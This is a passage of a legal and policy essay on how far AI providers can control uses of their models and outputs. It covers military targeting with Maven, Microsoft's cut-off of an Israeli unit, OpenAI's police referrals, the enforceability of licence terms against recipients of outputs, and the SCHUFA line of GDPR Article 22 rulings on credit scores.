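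If courts accept the security argument in full, a supplier's continuing control over its product would be a reason to exclude it. Most safeguards against misuse depend on some such control, so the government would consider the safest supplier to be one that had given up every means of enforcing its conditions. A narrower version of the argument is easier to accept. A military can reasonably demand notice of any change to a model and the right to test each version before using it, while leaving agreed limits in place.

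### Maven and the school at Minab

The war in Iran began the day after the talks collapsed. Palantir's Maven system, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that the system suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

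One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

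Nobody has publicly established whether Claude had any part in choosing the school. Maven contains many components, and an old entry in a military database could have put the building on a target list without a language model being involved. If Claude processed such an entry, it may have handled the information correctly and still passed on a false description of the building. Lubin's case of the compound in Gaza also involved a listing that nobody had updated.

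Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). His answer is plausible, since Anthropic supplied the model, Palantir built it into Maven and the military used Maven in secret. But it also means the company could not check whether its model had contributed to an error, let alone correct one. On Lepora and Goodin's account, such ignorance excuses a provider only if it could not and should not have known more. A provider that supplies a model for classified targeting knows in advance that it may never learn the results.

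The presence of a human proves little by itself, as with the clerk who clicks through 585 suspensions. A single team approving a thousand targets in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each and could hardly have checked any of them, while a hundred teams sharing the work would have had almost two and a half hours per target. The military also prepares many targets before a war starts. Outsiders can't judge whether the review was meaningful without knowing how many people reviewed each target, when they did so and what they could see.

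### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft was similarly short of information but still withdrew some services. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Sources told the reporters that the unit had used the recordings to choose bombing targets.

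Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Because of its privacy commitments, Microsoft did not read the ministry's files. It checked the Guardian's reporting against its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry had used in the Netherlands, and these supported parts of the reporting. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had given it information that Microsoft could not get from its customer's data.

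The withdrawal shows that a provider can enforce a condition against a military customer without seeing everything the customer does, but also that enforcement can come late. In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved its recordings off Microsoft's servers soon after the August article appeared, so Microsoft closed the services too late to affect them.

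Microsoft cut off particular services and kept its other work with the ministry, including cybersecurity. This is close to what a company should do under the UN Guiding Principles when it finds it is linked to a harm. It was also easier for Microsoft than a similar step was for Anthropic, because the customer was a foreign government's ministry that made up a small part of Microsoft's business and had no power to bar Microsoft from selling to everyone else. Anthropic tried to settle its limits before the harm, when limits do the most good, and its customer was its own government.

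### When the company reports its own users

AI companies also assess their users. Automated systems flag conversations that may break the rules, and staff review some of them. If a company passes a flag to the police, the company becomes the provider and the user becomes the affected person.

OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house in the United States, and Anthropic reports it to the relevant authorities. OpenAI explained in August 2025 that human reviewers look at conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and that it may tell the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Under its business contracts, OpenAI could also share information about abusive content after suspending a customer, if the law required it or if sharing was reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm.

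In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a user in British Columbia for conversations about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees knew of the case and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not alert them because it decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school. OpenAI then contacted the police and found that the user had opened a second account.

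OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had since loosened its test for referrals. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company considers one, and it would have reported the June account under the new rules. OpenAI also promised a direct line to the Canadian police.

The police held facts that OpenAI did not. Officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. A worrying conversation might have meant much more to someone who knew this. That is a good argument for referring some uncertain cases, because the recipient may be able to resolve them. It does not prove that the old threshold was too high, and nobody can know whether a referral eight months earlier would have prevented the attack.

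A lower threshold also sends the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. In an invented example, 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. With a high threshold, reviewers refer 60 of the 100 and another 140 people who pose no danger, so 30% of the referrals are correct. With a lower threshold, they refer 80 of the 100 and 3,920 others, so only 2% are correct. Reviewers find 20 more attackers but make 3,780 more mistaken referrals. That may be worth it if an officer makes a phone call or checks a file. It is much harder to defend if armed police arrive, as they did at Kenwood High School.

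The right threshold therefore depends on what the police will do with a referral, which OpenAI can't determine from the conversation alone. A direct line to the police helps, because the two sides can agree beforehand what a referral means and which checks should come first. It helps less when the user is in a country where the police treat protest as terrorism. There, even an accurate report of what someone wrote could lead to persecution, and the company would have to decide whether the danger to others was serious enough to justify giving the police that person's name.

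## Can a licence bind someone who merely receives an output?

A landlord who receives an AI assessment by email has usually never seen or accepted the AI company's terms. The company can enforce those terms against the landlord only if it has a legal right that binds people who never agreed to it. Copyright is such a right, but it exists only in certain works. A contract can restrict the use of almost anything, but it normally binds only the people who made it, a rule known as privity.

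### Copyright in machine-made text

Software licences usually rest on copyright. Anyone who copies a program without permission infringes the owner's right, so the owner can attach conditions to the permission. An AI report could carry conditions in the same way if someone owned the copyright in it.

In the United States, probably nobody owns the copyright in a report that a machine wrote by itself. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture made by a system he had built, the Creativity Machine, listing the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that a work needs a human author. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal.

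The court did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough for copyright, because Thaler had waived the argument that he was the author himself. Declining an appeal sets no precedent, so Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* goes too far when it says that the Supreme Court's refusal "essentially applies this principle nationwide". The Court could still take up the question in a later case, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out.

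The Copyright Office's 2023 guidance compares a prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist", so typing a request does not usually make someone an author. A customer who heavily rewrites a report may own the copyright in the human contribution, but the AI company would not, and the companies hardly claim otherwise. The law review article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) compares the terms of the main developers. Anthropic, for example, assigned customers its rights in outputs "if any", provided they complied with its terms, but that condition means little if there are no rights to assign.

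The law may differ in other countries. A 1988 British statute gives copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for creating it, although the government has consulted on removing this protection.

Even a valid copyright would be a poor way to control what people do with an assessment. Copyright covers acts such as copying, distributing and adapting a work, and it doesn't protect facts. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that breaking a licence condition infringes copyright only if the condition is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights. Copyright might therefore stop a lender from forwarding a report, but the lender could still pass on the facts in its own words, and a landlord who read the report could still turn an applicant away, because doing so involves no copying.

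### Contracts and strangers

A contract can be enforceable without copyright, but it requires agreement. American courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a box, but often refuse to enforce terms that a company merely posts on its site. Terms presented in a notice beside a sign-in button fall between these two cases. Most AI companies can show that their account holders agreed to their terms.

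A licence's contract terms cannot bind someone who only receives an output. Henderson and Lemley write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." IP, or intellectual property, includes copyright and patents.

The law makes an exception for land. In 1848 an English court held that a buyer of the garden in Leicester Square had to respect an earlier owner's promise not to build on it, because the buyer had known about the promise. Some American courts have also approved restrictions that bind later holders of a particular object or piece of software. Henderson and Lemley see no equivalent for AI outputs, because the company disclaims ownership of the text and there is therefore no property for the restriction to attach to.

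Legislatures have loosened privity mainly to give outsiders rights under a contract. Since 1999, English law has let outsiders enforce a contract term that was meant to benefit them, but it does not let two parties impose a duty on someone who never agreed to it.

### One report and three parties

Suppose a software firm accepts an AI company's terms, which forbid customers to infer anyone's religion without consent. The firm uses the company's model to write an accurate report on a rental applicant's spending and emails it to a landlord. The landlord infers the applicant's religion from her donations and rejects her because of it.

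| Who sues whom | Possible claim under American law | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI company sues the software firm | Breach of contract, if the terms made the firm answerable for its clients' conduct | Damages, if the company can prove a loss; it can also close the account without going to court |
| AI company sues the landlord | No contract and probably no copyright; perhaps a claim for inducing a breach, if the landlord knew the terms and persuaded the firm to break them | Usually none |
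| Software firm sues the landlord | Breach of contract, if the landlord accepted the same ban | Damages or a court order against further misuse |
| Applicant sues the AI company or the firm for breach of the terms | Usually none, because she is not a party | None under the contract |
| Applicant sues the landlord | Religious discrimination in housing | Damages or a court order |

The AI company's claim against the software firm is weaker than it looks. AI companies generally let customers share outputs, so the firm may have broken no promise by sending the email. Contract damages also compensate a claimant for its own loss, and the AI company has lost little more than some reputation. The applicant, who has lost a home, has no contract to sue on.

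The applicant's best claim comes from anti-discrimination law, which applies to the landlord whether or not anyone sent a copy of the AI company's terms. She would have the same claim if a person had written the report.

The software firm could require the landlord to accept the ban before it sends anything. That agreement could also name the AI company as a beneficiary with its own right to enforce the ban. Apple requires developers in its app store to include a similar term in their licences, which lets Apple enforce the licence against the person who installs the app. An AI company could require such a term from customers who sell assessments, but the protection would end as soon as someone forwarded a report without obtaining a new agreement.

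Trade secret law can also bind someone who never agreed to the licence, if they know or should know that the information came from someone who broke a duty of confidence. This might cover a report that only a few people have seen, if its secrecy gives it commercial value. But a provider that relies on secrecy has a reason to keep the report from the person it affects, who may be best placed to spot a mistake in it.

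Laws against computer hacking are less useful. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a Georgia police sergeant searched a licence plate database for money. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that he had not violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. The Act is therefore unlikely to cover someone who merely received the result of such a search.

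### When copyright law overrides a contract

Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies' terms may be unenforceable even against the customers who accepted them. Their argument starts from the lack of copyright in outputs. They think model weights lack copyright too, because an automated training process sets them and they serve a function.

Under the rule of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law. The US Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. The bar also covers material that copyright doesn't protect. Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, so a state can't let a private company take exclusive control of them. *Shadow Derivatives* similarly says that copyright law leaves systems and methods unowned as "a policy choice".

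American courts disagree about how far such licences can be enforced. The leading case for enforcing them is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a man bought a telephone directory on disc and sold access to its listings online, although the licence allowed only non-commercial use. A federal appeals court enforced the licence, reasoning that copyright restricts everyone, whereas a contract restricts only the parties to it.

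Under *ProCD*, a contract escapes preemption because it doesn't bind strangers. A licence that claimed to bind every later recipient of an output would look much more like copyright, so that argument would no longer protect it from preemption.

Other courts have been less willing to enforce such terms. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics that the site does not own, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. In 2022 an appeals court in New York held that copyright law overrode the claim, because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which copyright law already governs. In 2024 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, dismissed claims by the social media company X against Bright Data, which had collected public posts from X and sold them. He objected that X would "entrench its own private copyright system" over posts that belonged to its users,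 and would prevent uses that copyright law deliberately allows.

Henderson and Lemley think bans on training rival models are the most likely to fail, because they resemble the terms in the Genius case and also restrict competition. Bans on harmful uses have a better chance. A rule against impersonating people, for example, protects privacy and reputation, which lie outside copyright. Even bans on harmful uses could fail if other courts adopt Judge Alsup's approach, although he accepted that copyright law does not override state privacy laws.

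Under this distinction, a term that forbids using an assessment to decide whom to arrest restricts conduct and has little to do with copying, while a term that forbids forwarding the assessment restricts distribution, which is one of the rights that copyright covers. The ban on forwarding would do more to keep the assessment from reaching people who should not have it, but it may be easier to challenge unless the provider can show that it protects the privacy of the person described.

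A provider that wins in court may still recover little. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be hard to calculate, and an individual customer may be unable to pay them. They found that model developers had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or a court order for breach of these terms. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer who had built a bot imitating Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. When websites used openly available image models to make sexual pictures of people without their consent, which the developers' licences prohibited, the San Francisco city attorney sued the websites.

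AI companies have a particular reason to avoid going to court to enforce their own terms. They train their models on other people's websites, many of which prohibit this in their terms. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) explains that these bans are loosely enforced, partly because it isn't always clear when they bind anyone. If an AI company persuaded a court to enforce its terms, the ruling could help those websites sue the company. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic over the use of Reddit's data for training, a claim that Anthropic disputes (Reuters, *Reddit sues AI startup Anthropic for allegedly using data without permission*, 2025).

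### Should a statute do this instead?

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. Companies write their terms alone, whereas the public can influence the political process that produces a statute. Companies may also enforce terms that protect their business before terms that protect other people. Broad terms can deter useful work while doing little to stop criminals. For instance, the policy for Meta's Llama 3.2 model forbade users from circumventing its safety measures and made no exception for researchers who test them in good faith.

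The best reply is that private terms can cover conduct that a government can't or won't prohibit. The First Amendment prevents American lawmakers from banning much hateful or false speech, but a company can refuse to let customers use its model for it. Henderson and Lemley accept this point. It matters less for assessments, since American governments already regulate how lenders, landlords and employers use information about people. Private terms matter more when the recipient is abroad, such as the security service that wants a list of political donors, because its own country's laws are unlikely to forbid that use. However, a contract with such a government may offer little protection either.

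Another reply is that terms can work without a lawsuit. Many people think they ought to keep a promise even if no court would enforce it, and companies often obey a doubtful clause to avoid the cost of arguing about it. Henderson and Lemley also concede this, but they warn that such terms can give a false sense of security. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) goes further and proposes rules that would void problematic terms and penalise companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Such penalties would make sense for clauses that take away customers' rights, but they could do harm if they also discouraged companies from stating limits that protect third parties.

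A statute can also require licences to include particular terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative AI to put hidden labels in their systems' outputs. If a developer licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the labelling working, and the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the company has disabled it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone will enforce the contract term. But the Act also requires the licensee to stop using the system once the developer revokes the licence, and that duty doesn't depend on a contract or a copyright. The Act covers only those who hold the system, so someone who merely receives a labelled output has no duty under these provisions to keep the label.

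The case for a statute is strongest where someone merely receives an output, because the provider has no account to close.

### Responsible AI Licences

The most ambitious attempt to pass a licence's conditions on to later recipients came from researchers who release their models openly. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Danish Contractor and colleagues proposed licences that let people use, change and share a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. They borrowed the method of passing on conditions from open-source software, where some licences require anyone who shares a modified program to share it on the same terms. The resulting licences are called Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL.

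BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. The licence forbids, among other uses, giving medical advice, making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model must bind the next user to the same restrictions.

In a separate clause on outputs, BigScience's licence claims no rights in them but makes the user accountable for each output and its later uses, and says that no use of an output may contravene the licence. Legally, this clause can bind only the person who accepted the licence, although "no use" read literally would include the landlord's. It makes that person answerable for what the landlord does, which may encourage more care, but it gives BigScience no claim against the landlord. The duty to pass on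 the list applies to the model and to models derived from it, including ones trained on BLOOM's outputs, but not to an output itself, such as a report in an email.

Meta's licences for its Llama models have treated outputs mainly as a commercial matter. The Llama 2 licence of July 2023 barred users from using the model's output "to improve any other large language model". With Llama 3.1, a year later, Meta dropped that ban and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name. Meta's rules on harmful uses are in a separate policy, whose Llama 2 version forbade users to infer or disclose sensitive information about people without the rights and consents the law requires. That rule would cover some assessments of people.

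| | BigScience licence | Llama 2 and 3.1 licences |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on outputs | No use may contravene the licence | Llama 2: no training of other language models; Llama 3.1: a naming rule for derived models |
| Main concern | Harm to other people | Competition, then credit for Meta |
| Can it bind someone who only receives a report? | No | No |

Both approaches have a weakness even for people who download the model. An open-source licence works because a user who breaks it loses permission to copy the program. If copyright doesn't cover model weights, nobody needs permission to copy them. A user who clicked to accept the terms may still be bound by contract. But people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or removed, and those who download these copies may not have agreed to any terms. Meta sent takedown notices when unofficial copies of its first Llama model appeared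 online, but gave up as the copies spread.

### Has anyone enforced a condition against a recipient?

No AI company appears to have sued a mere recipient of an output for using it in a forbidden way. The disputes since Henderson and Lemley's article involve people who dealt with the provider directly.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of breaking its terms by training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic said they had used thousands of fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). In June it made a similar accusation against the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, alleging 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation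 campaign against Claude*, reported that Anthropic had taken this complaint to US senators.

These cases should be easier than the landlord's, because whoever opened the accounts would normally have had to accept Anthropic's terms. Yet Anthropic took its complaint to politicians. A foreign defendant and unsettled law would make a lawsuit harder. The White House has responded with policy. A memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, distinguishes mass copying from the routine practice of training small models on larger ones, according to Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else’s Work* (2026).

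The lawsuit between the legal technology companies Fastcase and Alexi shows what a provider can ask for when it has a direct contract. Fastcase licensed its legal database to Alexi in 2021 and says the terms barred Alexi from using the data to build a rival service. Court opinions have no copyright in the United States, so for much of this material the contract matters more than copyright. Fastcase ended the licence and sued. It wants a permanent injunction, damages, Alexi's profits and the destruction of the trained data and model weights, according to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*. Alexi denies any breach. In December 2025 it asked the court to restore the arrangement while the case continued, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*. Fastcase can make these demands because Alexi signed the licence. It would have no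 such contract with a law firm that had only received a memo from Alexi.

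## When does European law treat the score itself as the decision?

A rejected tenant can't sue an AI company under a contract she never signed, but European data protection law gives her rights against companies that process her personal data, whether or not she has dealt with them. The main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A company that only sells scores could argue that the rule didn't apply to it because its customers made the decisions.

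*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, is a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the last word on EU law. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it would not disclose the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

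The Wiesbaden court saw that OQ could get no explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA said it had made no decision, and the lender that had made one didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be the decision.

### Three conditions and a gap

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

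The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble says that a decision may include "a measure", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU concluded that the word is broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring met the second condition, profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

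The third condition depended on what lenders did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court supported this reading by pointing to the gap that the Wiesbaden court had noticed. If scoring counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, Article 22 would not apply to the agency even though its score largely determined the outcome, and people in OQ's position would get no explanation from either company.

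The gap argument is strongest for the right to an explanation, since the CJEU put the duty to explain on the party that has the information. It is a weaker reason to apply the rest of Article 22 to the agency. The Court could have treated the lender's refusal as the only decision and left the lender to get an explanation from the agency. But each lender would then have depended on the agency's willingness to disclose what it regards as a trade secret.

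The CJEU also did not investigate how much lenders relied on SCHUFA scores. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out that the wording of the Wiesbaden court's question suggested the score played a determining role. Later claimants would have to prove that the score played that role.

### What the scorer must do

Once a score counts as a decision, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The scoring agency, like every company, also needs a legal basis under the GDPR for processing the data.

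Under the contract and consent exceptions, the affected person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also provide suitable safeguards, which the CJEU read as including sound statistical methods, measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors, and protection against discrimination. The agency must tell people that it makes automated decisions and, if they ask, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

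These duties still leave the person dealing with two organisations, because neither can put everything right.

| What the person wants | Credit agency | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| To know why the score was low | Can explain | Usually can't |
| To know which score was needed for the loan | Often doesn't know | Can explain |
| To correct a wrong entry in the agency's file | Can correct it | Can only report it |
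| To reverse the refusal | Can only send a new score | Can reverse it |

Human intervention at the agency therefore gives a loan applicant only limited help. A SCHUFA employee may find that the agency has confused two people with the same name and correct the score, but only the lender can reconsider the loan.

The duties mostly address error, but Article 22 also limits one kind of misuse. An automated decision may not be based on data that reveal political opinions, religion, health or other especially sensitive matters, unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The GDPR's separate purpose limitation rule forbids companies from collecting data for one purpose and then processing them for an incompatible one. It applies no matter how little the recipient relies on the score.

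### When the provider doesn't know how its score is used

Under the SCHUFA test, a provider's legal position depends on how its customers use the score. Suppose an agency sends the same score to two banks. The first rejects everyone below a cut-off, and the second uses the score only to choose which documents to request. The agency has made an automated decision about the first bank's applicant but probably not about the second's.

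The law would also treat the flag for undeclared political payments differently depending on who receives it. The payment company suspends customers on the flag alone, so producing the flag would count as a decision if the suspension significantly affects the customer. The flag also reveals political opinions, which makes it very hard to justify. The tax office checks each flag, so whether it relies strongly on the flags depends on how often its inspectors depart from them, which the provider can't see. A right to an explanation would not protect donors from the security service. To justify refusing to supply that service, the provider would need to rely on rules about the purposes of data use and transfers abroad.

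A provider could try to protect itself with a contract in which lenders agree not to rely on the score alone. The best argument for accepting this defence is that the lender controls its own procedures. If it promises to consider other evidence and then does not, it seems unfair to treat the provider as having made the decision. Hart and Honoré's test also supports the defence.

However, the CJEU's test concerns what lenders do. A bank can comply with a ban on using the score "alone" by also looking at an applicant's income and employment, yet still refuse almost everyone with a low score. If the contract's wording settled the matter, agencies could reopen the gap by adding one sentence to their standard terms. A term would make a difference if it stopped lenders from drawing strongly on the score. The contract should therefore count as evidence of how lenders use the score, but as weak evidence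 if the agency never checks whether lenders comply.

An honest agency is still at risk from customers who mislead it. Two days before the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held in another German case that authorities may fine a company for breaching the GDPR only if the breach was intentional or negligent. An agency that asked sensible questions and received false answers would have a good defence against a fine, but the affected person would still need an explanation.

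An agency can also measure reliance if it knows the outcomes. Suppose a bank's cut-off is 60, and 500 applicants score 60 and another 500 score 59. The two groups should be almost identical in other respects. If the bank accepts 450 of the first group and 50 of the second, the score determines the outcome in most of these cases. If it accepts 310 and 290, other evidence matters far more. Credit agencies can often make this comparison because banks report the loans they grant to them, but a company that sells tenant scores to landlords may never learn who got the flat.

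The Court did not say how large such a difference must be. *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, an analysis published by the policy institute cep just after the ruling, noted that the Court had left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it. Experiments can partly answer how readily people follow a score, but the courts had to decide cases without waiting for the results.

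### Who has to prove reliance?

German trial courts often helped claimants. In March 2025, according to PayTechLaw, the regional court in Bamberg inferred strong reliance on SCHUFA's score from its commercial use and from banks' letters. The court accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a decision. A month later, the regional court in Bayreuth presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a company that pays for an agency's service relies strongly on its scores, unless the agency can show otherwise.

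The Bayreuth presumption is easy to apply, but payment shows only that a score is useful to a bank. The bank might buy it to confirm a decision it has nearly made, or to set an interest rate. Nearly every commercial customer pays, so the presumption would cover both banks in the example above.

Some courts looked at whether anyone had used the score at all. In *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), a notice in a case from Augsburg, an appeal court took the view that a score doesn't affect the person if no third party has seen it, so Article 22 gives no right to stop an agency from producing it.

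Austria's data protection authority also applied the CJEU's test to KSV1870, a credit agency, after an energy supplier turned down a customer because of a poor score. This extended the test beyond bank loans. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court confirmed that a credit report passed to a third party can significantly affect someone if it plays a decisive role in the third party's decision (VwGH, 2026).

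Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest court for civil cases, ruled on a question of proof on October 21, 2026. The case that Pfitzer (2026) describes in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* began in October 2023, when SCHUFA sent a man a letter listing the scores about him that it had given its customers over the previous year. His estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in answers to one bank, and the letter did not explain why. A regional court rejected his demand for an explanation. The appeal court in Dresden partly accepted the demand and thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed him.

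The Federal Court set aside the Dresden ruling against SCHUFA and three similar rulings, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that all four cases would return to Dresden. The judges held that a person can demand an explanation under this part of the GDPR only if a third party relied strongly on the score when deciding about a contract. SCHUFA says it never sends customers its "base score", which it calculates only for the person concerned. If the Dresden court finds this is true, the man can't demand an explanation of that score.

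But the Federal Court made reliance much easier to prove. A claimant must show that the agency sent a score to a company, and that the company or an affiliated one made an unfavourable decision about a contract around the same time. Judges will then presume that the score was largely responsible for the decision. The court thought the right might be worthless in practice without this presumption, because each of the three parties knows only part of what happened.

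This presumption is better than the Bayreuth one because it starts from a particular refusal, though it will still sometimes be wrong. In an invented example, 100 people are refused soon after an agency sends their scores, and the score was decisive for 70. If claimants had to prove what happened inside the bank, perhaps five of the 70 could do it. Under the presumption, all 70 would get an explanation, and so would the other 30 unless the agency could show that their refusals had another cause. Giving up to 30 unnecessary explanations is worthwhile if 65 people get one they would otherwise have missed. The balance would be less clear if a court used the same presumption to ban an agency from producing scores.

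In an argument similar to the one about contracts, SCHUFA said that German banking law requires banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, so a bank that obeyed the law would not leave the decision to SCHUFA. The Federal Court replied that this duty is no evidence of how much weight banks give the score in practice. It expressly departed from the stricter standards set by several appeal courts, including those in Munich, Hamm and Stuttgart.

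Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares the new presumption to lightning and thunder. If a refusal follows a score, the court assumes that the score caused it. Hubrig says this reverses the burden of proof, but that is a slight overstatement, because SCHUFA only has to cast enough doubt on the presumption, not prove the opposite. SCHUFA will usually need evidence from the bank to cast that doubt. The ruling therefore gives agencies a reason to find out how their customers use scores, and perhaps to make them keep records.

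Hubrig mainly objects that people must lose a loan or a flat before they can learn how the scoring works. This is a serious problem when the score rests on an error. Someone who could see beforehand that a wrongly recorded old debt was lowering their score might have the record corrected before applying, whereas an explanation after the refusal may come too late to save the flat. However, the Federal Court's reading follows the CJEU's test closely, because a score that no one has used against a person has not yet had a significant effect on them. People can still request the personal data that an agency holds about them, even if they can't demand the full logic.

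### What counts as an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the CJEU explained what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated check found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, the credit agency that carried out the check, would not fully explain its assessment, citing trade secrecy.

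The Court held that an agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result might help more. For example, an agency could say that the applicant would have passed without one unpaid bill from 2023.

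An agency can't refuse to explain a score just by claiming a trade secret, as SCHUFA originally did with OQ. If it thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. The agency doesn't have to publish its model, but each contested case takes longer.

German courts have since applied this to SCHUFA. In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court ruled that SCHUFA had to explain individually how it had given a score of 85.96% to a consumer whose loan application later failed, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The Federal Court, assuming the scores had been decisive, found the October 2023 letter inadequate. The letters in the four cases included ratings, probabilities of payment and the risk attached to each type of data (Schebitz 2026,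 *SCHUFA-Auskunft*). But the man in Pfitzer's case couldn't tell how SCHUFA had rated each type of data or weighed one type against another. SCHUFA should also have answered obvious questions, such as why the same bank had received such different scores.

The Federal Court held that the man had no right under the GDPR to information about the scientific soundness of SCHUFA's model. An applicant can therefore learn that a short credit history lowered her score without learning how often people with that score repay their loans, or how well the agency tested the model on people like her. She can dispute wrong data about herself more easily than a wrong inference from correct data.

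### Germany's new section 37a

After the SCHUFA judgment, German agencies needed a law that authorised their scoring. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act regulated how companies used scores, but the Wiesbaden court had doubted that it authorised agencies to produce them. Section 37a, which replaced Section 31 on November 20, 2026, covers both producing and using scores.

Section 37a creates an exception to Article 22 but limits what agencies may put into a score. They may no longer use age, sex, names, account movements or address data, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026). The section also regulates when unpaid debts may count. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, welcomed the aim of legal certainty but thought the draft failed to provide it. It also objected to the absolute ban on address data. Addresses can help predict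 who will repay, so removing them may make some scores less accurate. The case for the ban is that a neighbourhood is often a proxy for income or ethnic origin, and an applicant can't correct a low score caused by the neighbours' debts.

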